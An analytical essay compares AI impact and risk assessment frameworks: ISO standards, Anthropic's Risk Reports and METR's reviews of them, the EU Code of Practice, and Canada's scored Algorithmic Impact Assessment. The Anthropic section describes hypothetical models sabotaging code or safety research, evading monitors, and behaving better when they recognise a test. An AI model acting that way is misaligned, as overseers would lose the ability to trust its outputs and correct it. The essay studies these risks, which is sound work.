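**Failure and misuse.** The published edition has separate headings for the impacts of system failure and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The final draft defines such misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. It would include busy nurses accepting every ranking without looking at the patient. A hacker who breaks into the tool to disrupt the hospital would not obviously count, since they are not an intended user. The hospital would need to cover that threat elsewhere, perhaps in a security assessment.

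**Approval and review.** The organisation decides who signs off the assessment, when it needs outside validation and how often to review it. The organisation also plans how to monitor the system. CMS adds that the organisation should work out how to report results internally and externally while protecting sensitive information.

### The taxonomy of harms and benefits

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42005 contains a taxonomy, or system of categories, for sorting harms and benefits. CMS describes it as a template that organisations can use to examine a system against a range of objectives, including fairness, security and privacy. The main text has eight headings for benefits and harms, which Standards Australia lists. They look like this when applied to the hospital's tool, with invented entries:

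| Heading | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | Records show who overrode a ranking | The hospital and vendor blame each other for a delay |
| **Transparency** | The hospital can publish how it orders the queue | Patients don't know that software ranked them |
| **Fairness and discrimination** | The same symptoms get the same ranking on every shift | Older patients with heart attacks rank too low |
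| **Privacy** | Fewer staff need to read a patient's notes | The vendor receives medical records |
| **Reliability** | Rankings stay consistent when nurses are tired | Accuracy falls after the hospital changes its forms |
| **Safety** | Patients with sepsis get treatment sooner | A patient with an emergency waits too long |
| **Explainability** | Nurses can see which symptoms raised a ranking | Nurses can't tell why a ranking is low, so they don't correct it |
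| **Environmental impact** | Fewer patients have to travel back after a missed diagnosis | The servers use electricity and water |

A table like this makes assessors look for benefits and harms under the same heading. It also makes empty cells visible, so if the hospital has filled in every benefit but only two harms, a reviewer can ask why.

But most of the headings name qualities of a system, so the hospital could write "consistent rankings" under fairness without checking whether the tool is consistently wrong about older patients. Assessors would have to fill in the table for each group to find that out, as with the hiring tool.

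Some effects also do not clearly fit under any of the headings. The introduction to the published edition lists "unwanted reductions in workforce" among the concerns about AI, but none of the eight headings is about jobs. If the tool allowed the hospital to employ fewer triage nurses, an assessor who relied only on the headings could overlook that effect. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 is better on this point because it suggests recording effects on employment and staff skills. It also includes financial consequences and accessibility among the areas to consider.

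### Where ISO/IEC 23894 and Annex B fit

ISO/IEC 23894 is the AI standard closest to ordinary risk management. It appeared in February 2023, before the other two, and Europe's standards bodies adopted it without changes as CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024). It follows the structure of ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice specific to AI. It starts from the organisation, stating that the purpose of risk management is "the creation and protection of value" and that risk management should address the organisation's needs.

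Affected people still appear throughout the guidance. Organisations should talk to diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, to tell them about harms and benefits and to learn from them. They should also expect AI to affect more people than they first foresee. Stakeholders can help define what counts as fair or biased. When an AI system replaces an existing system, the organisation can compare the two on safety, environmental, social, technical and financial grounds. The hospital could therefore compare its tool with its nurses in a risk assessment as well as an impact assessment.

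According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, the two meanings of "risk" often cause confusion. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42005 has a section headed "Differences between risk management and AI system impact assessment". In CMS's summary, the annex distinguishes organisation-wide risk management from the narrower assessment of an AI system, and shows how the results of the assessment feed into risk management.

techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, says in *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that the two standards compare the approaches by level (the system or the organisation), by whose impacts they cover, and by how they treat possible events and their likelihood. This fits CMS's summary and the text of ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital's impact assessment would examine one tool, but its risk assessment could also cover its dependence on one vendor for several tools.

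techUK also writes that impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts, while risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. That division is doubtful. In ISO/IEC 42001, choosing mitigations is a separate step after the risk assessment, and ISO/IEC 42005 has its own clause on measures to address harms and benefits. The article also describes ISO/IEC 23894 as a standard for managing bias, when it covers AI risk in general, so it is a weak guide to the wording of Annex B.

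The introduction to the published edition of ISO/IEC 42005, which is more reliable on the connection, states that an organisation managing its risks can use its understanding of foreseeable impacts on individuals and societies in its overall risk assessment. As in ISO/IEC 42001, the link runs one way, from the impact assessment to the risk assessment. This explains why the two assessments can share much evidence and still end with different lists.

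### How much the standards can secure

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that an organisation can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 but not against ISO/IEC 42005, which is guidance. An auditor certifying the hospital can check that it has a process for assessing impacts, has documented the results and has considered them in its risk assessment. The hospital does not have to use ISO/IEC 42005's method. CMS writes that organisations "must" do many of the things in the guidance, but these are obligations only if a law or contract requires them.

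A certificate is also weak evidence of how much harm a system does. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. One hospital could set its limit for misranked heart attacks at 5 per cent and another at 20 per cent. If the tool's error rate fell between those limits, it would fail at the first hospital and pass at the second, but both could hold the same certificate.

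The clause sets no threshold for which systems need an impact assessment, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes the requirement as applying to systems with a high potential impact. The accompanying guidance suggests that each organisation define when to perform an assessment, based on factors such as how critical the system's purpose is and how sensitive its data are. In practice, this may have the same result as a high-impact threshold, with each organisation deciding which systems are serious enough to assess.

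Patients would have difficulty checking the hospital's decisions. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the hospital to document the results of its assessment but not to publish them. Where appropriate, the hospital "can" share them with interested parties that it defines itself. An optional control does call for a way for people to report a system's adverse effects. A patient who wanted to compare the hospital's assessment with the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005 would also have to pay 181 Swiss francs for the 39-page document, or 213.50 Australian dollars for Standards Australia's edition.

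Organisations also have mixed reasons to do the work well. techUK concedes that impact assessments are not easily tied to commercial need, and that companies keen to make a profit often misunderstand and fear human rights. CMS recommends the standard to company lawyers because it can help a firm satisfy clients, protect its reputation and show regulators that it took care. These benefits to the firm may persuade it to start an assessment, but they give it less reason to keep looking once it has found enough to reassure its clients, especially if the remaining harms fall on people who are unlikely to complain.

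## Company risk reports on the most capable AI models

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation starts its risk assessment from its own objectives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk assessments that start from harm to the whole world but cover only the worst harms.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first published under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those that only its staff can use. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the situation as of July 15. It covers three dangers: misalignment (models acting against people's intentions) in high-stakes settings, AI that rapidly speeds up research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

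### The harm and what would have to happen

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's law on advanced AI sets a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage.

The misalignment section concerns models that powerful organisations, such as governments and AI companies, rely on for important work like writing critical code. Such a model could use its access to manipulate decisions, introduce security flaws or distort the results of safety research. These acts might not be catastrophic, but they could make a later catastrophe more likely. In February, Anthropic gave priority to cases in which a model would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 2 per cent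 to 3 per cent.

For this to happen, a model would have to act harmfully, have enough access to do serious damage, and get past the people and software that watch it. Besides models with a settled plan to do harm, Anthropic considers models that pursue dangerous goals only in some situations and models that make innocent mistakes at critical moments.

Anthropic considered this kind of harm very unlikely if a model can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people review its work closely. It considered the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though this depends on the models' goals and how well people monitor them. Anthropic's most capable model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but it was reliable only at a smaller set of simpler tasks. The company rated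 the risk "very low but not negligible".

### How Anthropic reached "low" in August

The August argument consists of eight claims. Several of them depend on whether Anthropic already knows about a misalignment, and whether the misalignment is pervasive (present across most of a model's work) or context-dependent (present only in certain situations). The main claims fit together like this:

| Possible source of catastrophe | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about its safeguards |
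|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment it knows about** | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| **Unknown, context-dependent misalignment** | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| **Unknown, pervasive misalignment** | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| **Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose** | Risk is low | No separate claim |

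The other two claims support the whole table. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The second is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

The safeguards include monitoring how staff use the models, human review of code changes, isolated environments for training and testing, and protection of the model weights. Anthropic thinks its customers' use of the models is less likely to lead to catastrophe than its own use, but it is also less sure that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe arising from customers' use.

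Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its earlier models did not turn out to be misaligned in this way. Experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes and an examination of how the company trained its current models each suggest that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely. Tests of the models' behaviour are also evidence against it.

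Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong argument, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of the four reasons would fail for 30 per cent of badly misaligned models, wrongly reassuring Anthropic that they were safe. All four would fail together for fewer than 1 per cent of such models if the errors were independent, but could do so for 30 per cent if the errors had a single cause. One possible shared cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous capabilities emerge suddenly as models grow.

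Anthropic's risk ratings have risen over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2, its strongest internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly.

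### Where METR agreed and what it found inadequate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. Their judgment will therefore stop holding as models become more capable, unless the safeguards and training improve too.

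Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If such methods often miss higher risks, a "low" rating is weak evidence that a model is safe. For example, if the methods rated 95 per cent of safe models "low" but also 80 per cent of dangerous ones, someone who began with even odds that a model was safe would be only 54 per cent sure after reading the rating.

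Anthropic withheld some examples from the published report, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People can't properly challenge an assessment if they see only the more favourable evidence.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for outside evaluators.

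METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In an earlier one, about Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August version using extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

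METR repeatedly accepted the conclusion while doubting the argument for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, attributes this to the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to pass the tests. A reviewer therefore has to rely largely on judgement, as Anthropic does.

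### Harms and people outside the reports

Suppose the employer from the earlier example builds its hiring tool on Claude. A Risk Report would not cover the tool's 60 extra mistakes a year about returning carers, a chatbot's false medical advice or the loss of a translator's job, because none of these is a catastrophe on the scale Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic says it considers other risks important too, and that its usage policy and other research address different concerns. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that "low risk" in a Risk Report does not describe Claude's overall effect on people.

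The February summary describes in some detail who might cause a disaster. For weapons, it distinguishes individuals or small groups with few resources from better-resourced teams with expert backing. It doesn't identify who would suffer most. A catastrophe that didn't kill everyone would affect people unequally. A pandemic, for example, might kill more old people and more people who live far from a hospital. Anthropic also warns that rapid automated research could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations", which implies that some people would gain power and others would lose it. An impact assessor would have to ask who would be in each group.

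The reports do resemble an impact assessment in one respect. Anthropic estimates "marginal" risk, which is what its models add to the danger from other developers' models. This is close to IAIA's definition of impact as the difference between acting and not acting. But the comparison can mislead when several companies sell similar models. If five companies sold models that gave a terrorist equally useful help, withdrawing any one of them would leave the danger unchanged, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Anthropic therefore also estimates the "absolute" risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

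Outsiders have attempted a broader assessment. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic that Caldecott and Jakob Thomä published before the company's shares went on sale. They examined its effects on jobs, elections, surveillance, young people's mental health, energy and water use, and the financial system, and in each area looked for the point beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Because their analysis covers a whole company, it can't replace an assessment of one hiring tool.

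### Where benefits enter Anthropic's decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has applied since July 8, 2026. On the policy's web page, Anthropic mentions AI's possible benefits to science, health care and education before its risks. Anthropic also uses its Risk Reports to consider benefits in the decision itself, and in February it concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". A risk assessment can therefore weigh benefits even when it concerns only catastrophic harm.

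The benefits in that test are unusual, though, because Anthropic based its conclusion on "keeping our company in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities". These include choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical and informing the world about the technology. Claude helping to diagnose a patient would count mainly as an example of what the company can do from its position. Of the February report's more than 100 pages, about four cover these benefits and less than one covers the final weighing of risks and benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's work at the frontier.

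Anthropic describes benefits to particular people in a separate document, its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In it, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office used to need up to a full day to produce a situation report on an Ebola outbreak, and now needs less than an hour with Claude. In Burkina Faso, staff used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The Ebola example compares before and after, as an impact assessment should, but the pneumonia example doesn't show whether staff would have noticed the spike anyway or how much sooner patients got treatment.

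### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

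The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way. Signatories first write a safety framework and then identify each model's systemic risks. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the Code's examples include discrimination and damage to public mental health. This search is wider than Anthropic's, but a harm still has to be large enough to count as systemic, so sixty wrong decisions at one employer would not qualify. The Act covers hiring tools through separate risk management duties for high-risk systems.

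Next, the provider describes how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is acceptable, the provider can go ahead. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The provider reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the outcome depends heavily on limits the organisation chooses itself, but here a regulator can question them.

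The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and giving assurance that the process works. For example, the head of a model's development might own its cyberattack risk while an auditor outside the team checks the assessment. Providers must also supply enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of this commitment.

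Providers define their limits mainly by what a model can do. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its usefulness to cancer researchers would not put it in a lower risk category. The provider would have to reduce the danger first.

### Should benefits count against a catastrophe?

One reason to leave benefits out is that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to weigh it against them. Suppose a model would save five million lives through better medicine but had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths would be 800,000, so the model would appear to do more good than harm. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the expected number would be eight million, and the model would appear to do more harm than good. Cotra's point about the lack of settled methods suggests that a tenfold error is quite possible,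 and if it led to everyone's death, there would be no chance to recover or learn from it.

Another reason for a fixed limit on risk is fairness, since a company and its customers receive many of the gains from a new model, but people who never use it or agree to it share the danger. A company also has an interest in finding that its own work is beneficial, and a fixed limit gives it less room to persuade itself that the benefits justify the risk.

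The main argument for counting benefits is that setting a limit on acceptable risk already requires a judgement about them. If benefits counted for nothing, a company could not justify even a "very low but not negligible" chance of disaster and should never build the model. An assessment that leaves out benefits still relies on that judgement, but readers can't see how the company made it.

Some benefits also reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the Public Benefit Report, Anthropic counts more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude before attackers could exploit them. An assessor who recorded only the ways a model could help attackers would overstate the danger it adds. Refusing to build a model can also be risky if a less careful company builds one instead.

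Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies partly on this last kind of argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei argues that the company can raise safety standards across the industry, and does so far more effectively from the frontier. Calvin had objected that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of what its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change matters to the argument over benefits because a company can pass a cost-benefit test by claiming a large enough benefit, whereas a firm commitment to stop applies however useful a model is.

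Any leading company can argue that the world is safer with it in front. If several companies believe this, each can justify continuing, and together they may create a danger that none of them would have accepted alone. The case for counting benefits is strongest when the benefit is a measurable reduction in catastrophic risk, such as a repaired security flaw, because assessors can then compare benefits and harms on the same scale. The case is much weaker for faster paperwork, higher revenue, or the good that a company hopes to do by staying ahead.

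## Canada's scored questionnaire for government decisions

Canadian federal departments must fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) when they automate decisions about people. The AIA is a questionnaire with fixed points for each answer, and the total determines which safeguards the department needs. Departments therefore have less freedom than Anthropic and the providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which choose many of their own limits on risk.

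The questionnaire comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for other departments. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, requires a department to complete an AIA and release the results before it starts using an automated decision system. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. They apply to both AI and simple rule-based software that a department developed or bought after April 1, 2020, including systems that only score applications for an officer.

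The questionnaire is called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated in May 2026) describes it as a "mandatory risk assessment tool". That description fits the scoring, in which points measure risk. However, departments must also write about a system's benefits and the people it could hurt most, the topics that supposedly distinguish an impact assessment from a risk assessment.

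### How the points add up

The current form has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions:

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, people served) | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
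| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigations | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

A department's raw score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels, from little impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). If the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score before working out the level.

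Suppose a department builds a system to decide applications for a housing benefit, and the department's answers give it a raw score of 90 out of 169. That is 53 per cent, which is Level III. The department also keeps good records, protects applicants' privacy and tests for bias, and these and other measures earn it 62 mitigation points. Because that is above the threshold of 61.6, the department takes 15 per cent off the raw score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II.

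The level determines the department's duties. The main ones are below. The rows on notices and explanations follow the directive's 2023 rules.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| **Outside expert review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| **Notice to the public** | None | Plain notice that the department uses automation | Also how the system works and what data trained it | Same as Level III |
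| **Explanation** | General, published | Also to each person refused | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| **Final decision** | System may decide | System may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |

The change in the last row matters most to the housing applicants. At Level III an official would have to make the final decision on every application, but at Level II the system could refuse people by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study of AI agents, confirms that a human decision is still required at the top two levels. At Level II the department would also no longer have to publish details of how the system works, or prepare the contingency plan that Levels III and IV require. It would still need at least one expert reviewer, and would still have to give an explanation to anyone it refused.

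The deduction gives departments a reason to invest in safeguards, but they get either all of it or none. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and would have to keep its human decision-maker. One more point, perhaps for a better log of changes to the software, would remove that requirement. On the current scale, this can happen to any system with a raw score between about 87 and 99.

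Consultation also carries too few points to affect the result much. A department that consulted nobody would lose ten points but could still earn up to 67 for other mitigations, well above the threshold. Some of those points are for work the directive already requires. In an earlier edition of the form, for example, departments earned two points for having a process for challenging decisions, which every department must offer.

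The questionnaire adds points instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, so many small technical concerns can produce a high total, while a simple system that does serious harm can get a modest one. A system with the worst possible answers about the type of decision and its effects would have 60 points and still need about 27 more from the rest of the form to reach Level III. A transparent program that used little data might not reach that total, even if a wrong decision could leave someone homeless.

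Officials set the points by judging how important each question is relative to the others, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), written for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. Using personal data, for example, raises the score. Two departments that give the same answers should therefore get the same level, which ISO/IEC 42001 can't guarantee. But because the points rest on officials' judgements, the percentages look more precise than they are.

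None of the four levels rules a system out. A very high score brings more duties but isn't a finding that the department should abandon the project. Under the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal, a successful challenge could have amounted to such a finding.

### Benefits on the form but not in the score

Officials added most of the questions about benefits after the directive's third review, in 2022–23. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the policy at the Secretariat, wrote that departments had sometimes adopted AI because it was a popular innovation rather than because they clearly needed it. They wanted departments to explain why automation was necessary and how they would keep it within its stated purpose. They preferred questions to a formal test of necessity because general criteria would be hard to define and apply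 consistently.

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the revised questions. A department has to describe the positive effects it expects for clients and Canadian society. It also has to give its performance targets, current performance and the change it expects from the system. Finally, it has to state whether it considered alternatives without automation and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system. If the employer in the earlier hiring example were a federal department, it would have to report its recruiters' current performance and the improvement it expected from the tool.

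These answers can't reduce the score, because answers in the risk areas can only add points. A system that would pay benefits a month sooner gets no deduction. In one published assessment, a department got zero points for calling its system "very effective". It got two points for stating that it could not deliver the service on time without the system, so the department's need for the system slightly raised the risk score.

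Keeping benefits out of the score makes sense because the people who complete the form usually want their project to go ahead, and an optimistic forecast could let them avoid a safeguard if benefits counted. The drawback is that nobody has to judge whether the benefits are large enough to justify the harms.

The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs would exceed its potential impacts, but the question is not in the spring 2025 list. A yes from the project team would have been weak evidence unless the team had to measure both effectiveness and impacts.

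Other revisions require departments to look much more closely at affected people. They must now state whether some groups will suffer the most significant negative effects, and describe them. They report whether they have tested the system's performance for people of different ages, genders, races and disabilities, and whether any differences are justified. They must also consider what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or excludes, and whether those it doesn't cover could lose out.

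The wording on harm also changed. Departments used to rate what the effects on people's rights "will likely be", but now rate what they "may be", which makes it harder to dismiss a serious effect because it is improbable. These changes make the questionnaire, which describes itself as a risk assessment, look more like an impact assessment, although its score still measures risk.

### Unknown answers and changing systems

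The Secretariat instructs departments that don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option for the question". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

The difference can be large enough to change a system's level. In an earlier edition of the form, a department got four points if its system used data from several sources and another four if it connected to other computer systems. If the current form uses the same weights, a team that hasn't settled either question could leave out eight points. The housing system's raw score would then fall from 90 to 82, which is 49 per cent of the maximum, and the system would drop to Level II even without a deduction for mitigations. It would be safer to choose the highest-scoring answer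 until the department knows the correct one.

Some newer questions reduce the problem by letting departments answer "unsure" if they explain their uncertainty. A department can give this answer when asked whether its training data represent the people it serves or contain biases that could lead to discrimination.

Departments complete the form at the start of design, when the results can still guide consultation and safeguards, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. Many questions change to suit the stage. For example, a department states at the design stage whether it will consult the clients most affected, and before launch whether it did so.

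The second round should replace early guesses with facts, and the department publishes that version as the final result. People can read it before the system starts making decisions about them, but by then the department has usually spent its money and made its main design choices, which limits what the public can do with the assessment.

After launch, departments must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat lets them decide how often to schedule reviews, but suggests more frequent ones for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or fall in Level III or IV.

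Outside experts provide another check, but only for systems at Level II or above. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they should first compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. But a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I doesn't need a peer review, so there may be nobody looking for the mistake.

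### The Employment Insurance assessment

In a published Level I assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada examined a system that sorts requests to recalculate Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who have lost their jobs. New information about a claim, such as a corrected record from an employer, can mean that the department has paid someone too much or too little. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the workload at about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, with a surge to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

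The system uses a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close older cases in the "no change" group and have officers concentrate on the others. Claimants who are owed money might get it sooner if officers stopped working through thousands of cases where recalculating doesn't change the benefit.

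The department used version 0.10.0 of the form, which, according to a release note on GitHub, added the questions from the third review. The system got 30 raw points and 29 mitigation points, with no deduction, and fell in Level I. The Secretariat's earlier tool page describes a form with 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those on the current form.

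Questions about data contributed 18 of the 30 raw points, including four each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other systems. The five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment contributed one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to all five.

The department gave thin reasons for those ratings. Six of its answers contain the same paragraph, word for word, about reducing the backlog so that officers can concentrate on important cases. The paragraph fits three of those answers, which describe the benefits of automation or the reasons for it. In the other three, the department was supposed to explain why the effects would be brief, and why there would be little effect on people's rights or on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. There, it stated a benefit instead of examining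 a possible harm. It did the same in its answer on the environment, which it justified with a similar explanation about officers' time.

The answer on claimants' finances was more informative. The department said the model was 90 per cent accurate at identifying claims whose benefits would stay the same. It acknowledged that, in the worst case, the system would mark a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more money.

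The 90 per cent figure has at least two possible meanings. If nine in ten of the closed cases are correct, closing 100,000 would leave 10,000 people with a benefit that is too low or too high. If the model finds nine in ten of the cases that need no change, the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses. To assess the impact, the department would need to compare how many people would get their money sooner with how many might never get it.

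As safeguards, the department said that staff would check a random sample of the "no change" cases by hand and that an officer would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. But the rules then in force did not require public notice for a Level I system, so an underpaid person might have no reason to ask. The department also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had recently lost their jobs.

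The department had consulted its own lawyers, privacy staff and policy teams, but nobody outside government. It had not analysed whether the data affected groups differently, and the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. The score was still Level I, so the department did not need an outside expert to review its answers.

Under the current questions, the department would have had to explain why it hadn't consulted the people most affected, describe who would be harmed most and rate the harm to anyone the system wrongly overlooked. The 2024 proposals would also have extended public notice to Level I. These revisions address gaps in the assessment, but a department could still answer the new questions by repeating a paragraph about its backlog.

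### How many assessments there are

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that each institution was responsible for publishing its own and that more would follow.

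By the third review there were five assessments. Bitar and colleagues gave several reasons for the low number: the directive did not cover systems from before April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions might not have known about the rules. They also cited a government briefing that counted more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20. The number of missing assessments can't be worked out from that figure, because the projects were at various stages of development and the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about people.

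Late publication was a clearer failure. Bitar and colleagues found that departments had released some assessments only after putting the systems into use. The directive had set no deadline, so the Secretariat added one in 2023 and required departments to publish peer review findings before launch. The same amendments extended the rules to internal services such as hiring, after reports that the government was using automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* presented the changes as a way to improve transparency and accountability.

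Kaye counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, nearly half of them from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, IRCC said that it had published more assessments than any other department, that nobody had found it in breach of the directive, and that it had a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. This is good evidence that IRCC did the required paperwork, but not that its assessments identified the important harms.

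The register of AI systems that the government released in November 2025 is much longer. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed its 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. About 160 of the systems (39 per cent) were in production, and another 44 per cent were still in development.

Subtracting 22 from 160 does not give the number of missing assessments. The two counts are more than a year apart, and departments may have published more in between. About 86 per cent of the registered systems are for internal use, and many summarise documents, transcribe speech or answer staff questions without helping to decide anyone's rights. Others may be too old for the directive to apply.

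Still, an outsider can't easily work out the correct number. Das and colleagues list what each entry records, including the system's purpose, users, data, developer and stage of development. Their list doesn't include whether the system has an impact assessment. If departments had to link to the assessment or explain why the system didn't need one, the public could see which systems lacked a required assessment.

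The consequences of breaking the directive range from extra training to financial penalties for officials, but Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed that a senior official sign a summary of each system's compliance before launch, and that the Secretariat itself publish an annual overview.

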